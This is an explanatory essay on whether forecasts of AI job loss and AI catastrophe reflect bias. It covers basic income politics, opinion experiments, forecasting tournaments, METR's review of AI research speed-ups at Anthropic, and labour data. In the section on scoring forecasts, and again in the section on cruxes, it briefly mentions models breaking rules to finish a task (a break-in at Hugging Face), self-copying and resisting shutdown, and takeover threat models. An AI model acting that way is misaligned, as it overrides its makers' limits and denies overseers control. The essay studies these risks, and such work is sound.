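Wanting basic income is probably not the main reason people forecast mass job loss, since people often hold one view without the other. In *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist counts three waves of support since 1900, the first of which ran from 1910 to 1940, before there were commercial computers. In the 1940s the economist Milton Friedman developed the negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the government instead of paying tax. Liu explains that Friedman wanted an alternative to central planning and paternalistic welfare. President Nixon proposed a version for families with children, but the Senate did not pass it.

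More recent supporters also have reasons that don't depend on machines. Natalie Foster, who runs the Economic Security Project, compares basic income to a trampoline that helps people living pay cheque to pay cheque find something better. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended a negative income tax in a 2014 book on automation. Yet in *Automation, Robots, and Job Losses Could Make Universal Income a Reality* (Darrow, 2017), McAfee calls thinking about a world without work "incredibly premature", and Brynjolfsson says such a world is decades away.

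Others accept the forecast of job losses but distrust basic income. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* predicts that AI will reach every part of the labour market, first in offices and later, through robots, in manual work. It warns that basic income could leave citizens with little power, because work is most people's main source of leverage. A government that supports its people but doesn't need their labour and taxes may not have to listen to them. This worry links job loss to gradual disempowerment, and it gives people who expect mass unemployment a reason to oppose the best-known remedy.

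The AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed weren't especially keen on basic income either. Still, many people in Silicon Valley both expect AI job loss and support basic income, as critics rightly note. But anyone who sincerely expects most people to lose their wages will want them to have another source of income, and so would probably support some such payment. A forecaster's support for it is therefore weak evidence that he made the forecast to promote it.

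### What warnings do to public opinion

A reformer who exaggerates job loss presumably hopes that frightened people will vote for redistribution. Political scientists and economists have tested whether they do.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). Telling people about their own chances of losing a job to automation changed their view of the threat, but not their politics. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), greater awareness of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers or reduce opposition to globalisation.

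Karen Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, surveyed 2,500 people in Britain. When she made them feel more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. It rose only when she added a political argument, which the Institute for the Future of Work summarises as the claim that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. The effect was especially strong among more educated people. Sanders often makes this argument, but the heads of AI companies, who are among the rich people it refers to, mostly don't.

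The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI, while a comparison group read nothing. The politician promised new jobs in one version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in another, and gave both sides in a third.

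Even in the comparison group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The gloomy statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the cheerful one lowered it by 2.6. But support for redistribution, which included basic income, higher minimum wages and better unemployment benefits, rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements, including the cheerful one, so fear probably didn't cause the increase. When participants were offered a real petition afterwards, about 43 percent said they would sign it and about 3 percent did.

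Some researchers have found larger effects. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, which changed the levels of tax and government payments the workers preferred. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. These participants became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk and liked the technology more than before. Using AI might therefore increase support for redistribution more than being warned about it.

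Workers who fear new technology often want limits on it rather than money. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* found that people who worried about technology wanted governments to slow it down, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation. Battiston and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

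These results fit poorly with Rushkoff's and Liu's explanation. Frightened workers ask for limits on technology, so an owner who hopes to avoid such limits would do better to say that little will change, or to offer basic income without predicting job loss.

Predicting that AI will transform work soon may not frighten people. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a study in which Anil Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when this would happen. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, only the forecast for 2060 made participants significantly more worried about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Amodei's forecast of mass layoffs within one to five years therefore looks like a poor choice if he only wanted to cause alarm.

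Advocates may not know about these findings. Altman wrote his post in 2016 and Yang began campaigning in 2017, before most of these experiments. People can exaggerate in the hope of an effect that never comes. The experiments also measured responses to only a single message. Years of warnings, or a few million actual layoffs, could change opinion much more.

### Political reasons to deny job loss

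People who dislike taxes and regulation have the opposite incentive, which is to find forecasts of mass job loss implausible. A small state is much harder to argue for if AI will replace most workers.

David Sacks dismissed mass government payments as a fantasy of the left in June 2025, and two months later he argued that fears of job loss were overhyped. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that basic income would turn people into zoo animals for the state to farm. He also opposes most regulation of AI and says it won't cause mass unemployment. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025 and promised that AI would never replace human beings. Each made a forecast that suits his politics, just as Sanders did. That doesn't make them wrong, and Andreessen can point out that earlier predictions of the end of work failed.

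Governments have another reason to be reassuring, because voters blame them for unemployment. The New York Review of Books wrote that the purpose of the 1966 commission was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes policymakers of the time enlisting economists against an "automation panic". The Johnson administration had also just cut taxes to increase demand, and it would have looked foolish if machines had been the real cause of unemployment. Despite these motives, the commission was right about the 1960s, and *The Triple Revolution* was wrong even though its writers had little to gain financially.

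Some people on the left also have reasons to play down the forecast. Liu wants workers to have a say in how firms use technology, which is harder to argue for if machines will soon do everything regardless of what anyone decides. She calls scepticism about widespread automation "healthy".

Politicians who accept the forecast of mass job loss can use it to argue for very different policies. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, lists basic income as one possible response, along with retraining, shorter hours, limits on workplace surveillance, robot taxes and moratoria. A conservative who wants better vocational training could use the forecast as easily as a socialist who wants a 32-hour week.

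## Whose forecasts came true, and whether argument moves the two sides

If people exaggerate the danger of AI, whatever their motive, their forecasts should on average overestimate how capable AI becomes, how many jobs are lost and how many disasters occur. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts about AI's capabilities and a few about jobs, but none about human disempowerment.

### Tests that AI passed early

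In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants finished in October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

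The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists AI's results on four well-known tests and the probability each group had given to each result.

| Test | Chance experts gave to the actual result | Chance superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
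| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This favours the experts' view of AI, but less strongly than four independent successes would, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores.

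A habit of hyping AI should have produced the opposite mistake. But these experts weren't the company heads whom critics accuse of hype, and the tournament's climate experts expected too much of climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that current trends will continue.

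Forecasters kept underestimating AI after ChatGPT. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how well the best model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the leap was smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together already solved three.

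The panel was also slow to expect results in mathematics. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Some panelists have raised their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

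The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between them. If experts had expected AI to have a large impact only because their jobs or grants depended on it, the superforecasters shouldn't have moved towards them after nine months of events. A large impact could still be a good one, and in the same survey 70 percent of superforecasters and 58 percent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

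Company heads sometimes expect too much. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the best model tested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, could only do software tasks that take people about an hour and a half with 80 percent reliability. But progress on this measure was also faster than the panel expected. Its median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

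### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Anthropic also estimates how much AI speeds up its own research, and METR has checked one of these estimates. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

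The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

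In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of this. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

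Anthropic rounded 1.97 down, although a company that used its models' power as advertising would have had a good reason to round it up. Anthropic may instead have had a motive to play the risk down, since announcing that it had reached a danger threshold would have been awkward three months before selling shares.

People who worry about AI had guessed low too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in informal polls in October, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't contradict METR, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in minutes may still wait days for the computers to run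 it. But an executive who hears such figures every day could easily come to expect too much.

### Jobs

Forecasters have been less successful with jobs, and most of their clear mistakes overstated the threat. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have passed, and AI now helps to read many scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton has since said that he got the timing wrong and was thinking only of image analysis. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals order more scans than they used to. Hinton made his forecast seven years before he began warning of catastrophe, so a wish to frighten people about AI doesn't explain the mistake.

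In May 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent by May 2030. HRD America reported in December that American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall. In a labour force of about 170 million, 4 percent is roughly 7 million people, and 10 percent would be 17 million. Unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years after the end of 2007, so 10 million more people could lose their jobs by 2030, but there is no sign of this in the figures yet.

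Anthropic's own economists have looked for early signs of job loss from AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduced a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. It combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for, and gives more weight to uses in which AI does the task by itself. If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should rise faster in the most exposed occupations than in others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that Peter McCrory found no such difference in July. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and no occupation in the government's database had all its tasks handled by Claude. But firms had become slower to hire young people in exposed occupations.

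McCrory has a stake in Anthropic's success, but economists elsewhere broadly agree with him. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds no "jobs apocalypse" in the data. It reports, however, that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, and thinks AI may be part of the reason. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points instead to a slowing economy, since hiring has weakened even in work that AI barely affects, such as summer jobs for teenagers.

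The most worrying estimate concerns people who were never hired. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The unemployment rate may not reflect this kind of change, because a law graduate working in a café counts as employed.

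The study names AI only as a possible cause. The fall began soon after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it. It also came after interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring spree. The size of the shortfall also depends on the trend chosen for comparison. Even if AI caused all of it and every missing worker were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher.

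Several of the best-known forecasts have not yet fallen due.

| Forecast | Falls due | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI does better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 | Hospitals still train and hire them |
| Musk, December 2024: AI probably surpasses any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Not due |
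| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0 percent, not due until 2030 |
| McCrory, July 2026: AI won't noticeably raise unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Holding, not due |
| Panel's median expert, 2025: white-collar employment grows by 2 percent | 2030 | Not due |

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but employers have changed more slowly than company heads expected. A general bias towards alarm doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have made forecasts of both capabilities and job losses too high. In radiology, Hinton was closer to the truth about how well machines would learn to read scans than about what hospitals would do with them. His example suggests that forecasters go wrong when they expect job losses to follow directly from test scores, a mistake people can make whether or not they own shares in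 AI companies.

### Why nobody can score forecasts of disempowerment

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score even if no catastrophe happens. Suppose Evan Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10 percent within ten years, a sceptic's is 0.1 percent, and a listener finds them equally credible. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the sceptic 99.9 percent. The listener's confidence that the sceptic was the better guide should then rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

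A further problem with gradual disempowerment is that people might disagree about whether it had happened. There is no agreed measure of how much influence humans have over their future, and they would not lose it on a particular day.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and found no significant link between accuracy and how much risk they expected by 2100. Short-range skill in the tournament is therefore not a useful substitute for long-run results in judging the two sides. More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, including one on labour force participation in rich countries. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

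Until then, people can check for the steps that would have to come before a takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI research, and METR's findings are some evidence of it. Another is models acting against their makers' wishes. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence of that, though breaking rules to finish a task is far from seeking power. Stronger evidence would be a model that, outside a test, copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down. For gradual disempowerment, stronger evidence would be a lasting fall in the share of people with paid work, together with officials being unable to take back decisions they had handed to machines.

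But if models become much more capable over several years and none of this happens, the danger is probably smaller than the warnings suggest. It would help if both sides said in advance what they expect, because either can easily explain away a surprise afterwards.

### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's minds during the tournament, though its organisers had hoped they would. The two sides had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, and they read each other's. The median specialist began with a much higher estimate of the danger than the median superforecaster. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among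 superforecasters.

They think this would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer had to fear an embarrassing result. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years, which supports this explanation. These believers also overestimated how much long-run risk other participants would see, as people often do when most of their friends agree with them.

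That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits sincere belief. Someone who thinks the danger will come from machines much cleverer than those of the next few years can honestly predict little harm before then.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive version that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Both groups therefore held unusually strong views, and their forecasts don't represent those of experts in general.

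Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outdoes humans at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
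| AI has severe bad effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group lowered its forecasts by five points, but many participants said the arguments were not why their forecasts changed. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for the remaining gap.

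The two sides disagreed mostly about speed. Both expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world, but the sceptics expected it to happen four centuries later than the worried participants did. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried participants reasoned from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real machines.

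Participants then looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and its absence would make the other side worry less. Yet the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Economic effects in the next few years, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes, so another mass layoff or a steady jobs report should do little to settle what these people think about extinction.

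### An hour at Harvard

Arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard University about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

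Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming nobody interferes with the companies, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
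|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had begun with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with the experts. An expert has already taken account of the arguments she knows, so hearing them again gives her no new evidence. She may also be attached to an opinion she has defended for years. The table fits either explanation, and only two experts changed their answers.

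Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and Soares wants the world to stop building such AI, so he had a stake in its success. They report its weaknesses openly. People who have just heard a speaker argue for something may feel some pressure to agree, and nobody surveyed a similar audience after a talk by a sceptic, which might have moved newcomers 12 points the other way. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most after about an hour, which should worry anyone who wants the public to judge these warnings for itself.

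### Bias or different starting points

Honest people can disagree for a long time if they start far enough apart, so lasting disagreement isn't proof of bias. The two medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration were 0.1 percent and 25 percent. Suppose a sceptic and a worried person start from those figures and see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. If both apply Bayes' theorem perfectly, the sceptic goes up to 1 percent and the worried person to 77 percent, which leaves them three times as far apart in percentage points. The sceptic would need three such findings in all, each independent of the others, to reach about 50 percent.

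Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the worried person's estimate from 25 percent to 3 and leave the sceptic's near zero, so the two would almost agree. If AI continues to behave well, then, the two sides' estimates should converge fairly quickly, unless the worried side refuses to update. The gap may widen for a while if AI behaves badly, even if both sides are reasonable.

*Why They Disagree* also suggests that the disagreement is honest. It finds that the speakers differ over definitions, facts, causes and moral values, although they all want AI to benefit humanity.

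Motivated reasoning remains possible, because an outsider can't distinguish it from unusual initial beliefs by watching how someone reacts to news. The Forecasting Research Institute raises the question of how much of the disagreement comes from motives unrelated to the truth. It found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they are well informed, but it also helps a belief survive in a circle of friends.

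A reader of the institute's summary argued that the two sides have unequal incentives, because people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. But superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. They earned it by assuming that dramatic change is rare, and that assumption led to poor forecasts about the mathematics tests.

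The collaboration may eventually provide a better test of motivated reasoning than anyone's account of their own motives. In 2023 its participants estimated how much the answer to each crux would change their views. Most of the answers will be known by 2030, and the institute can then ask the same people again. If someone said an answer would make them much calmer or much more worried, but then finds a reason not to change their view, that will be fairly good evidence of motivated reasoning.
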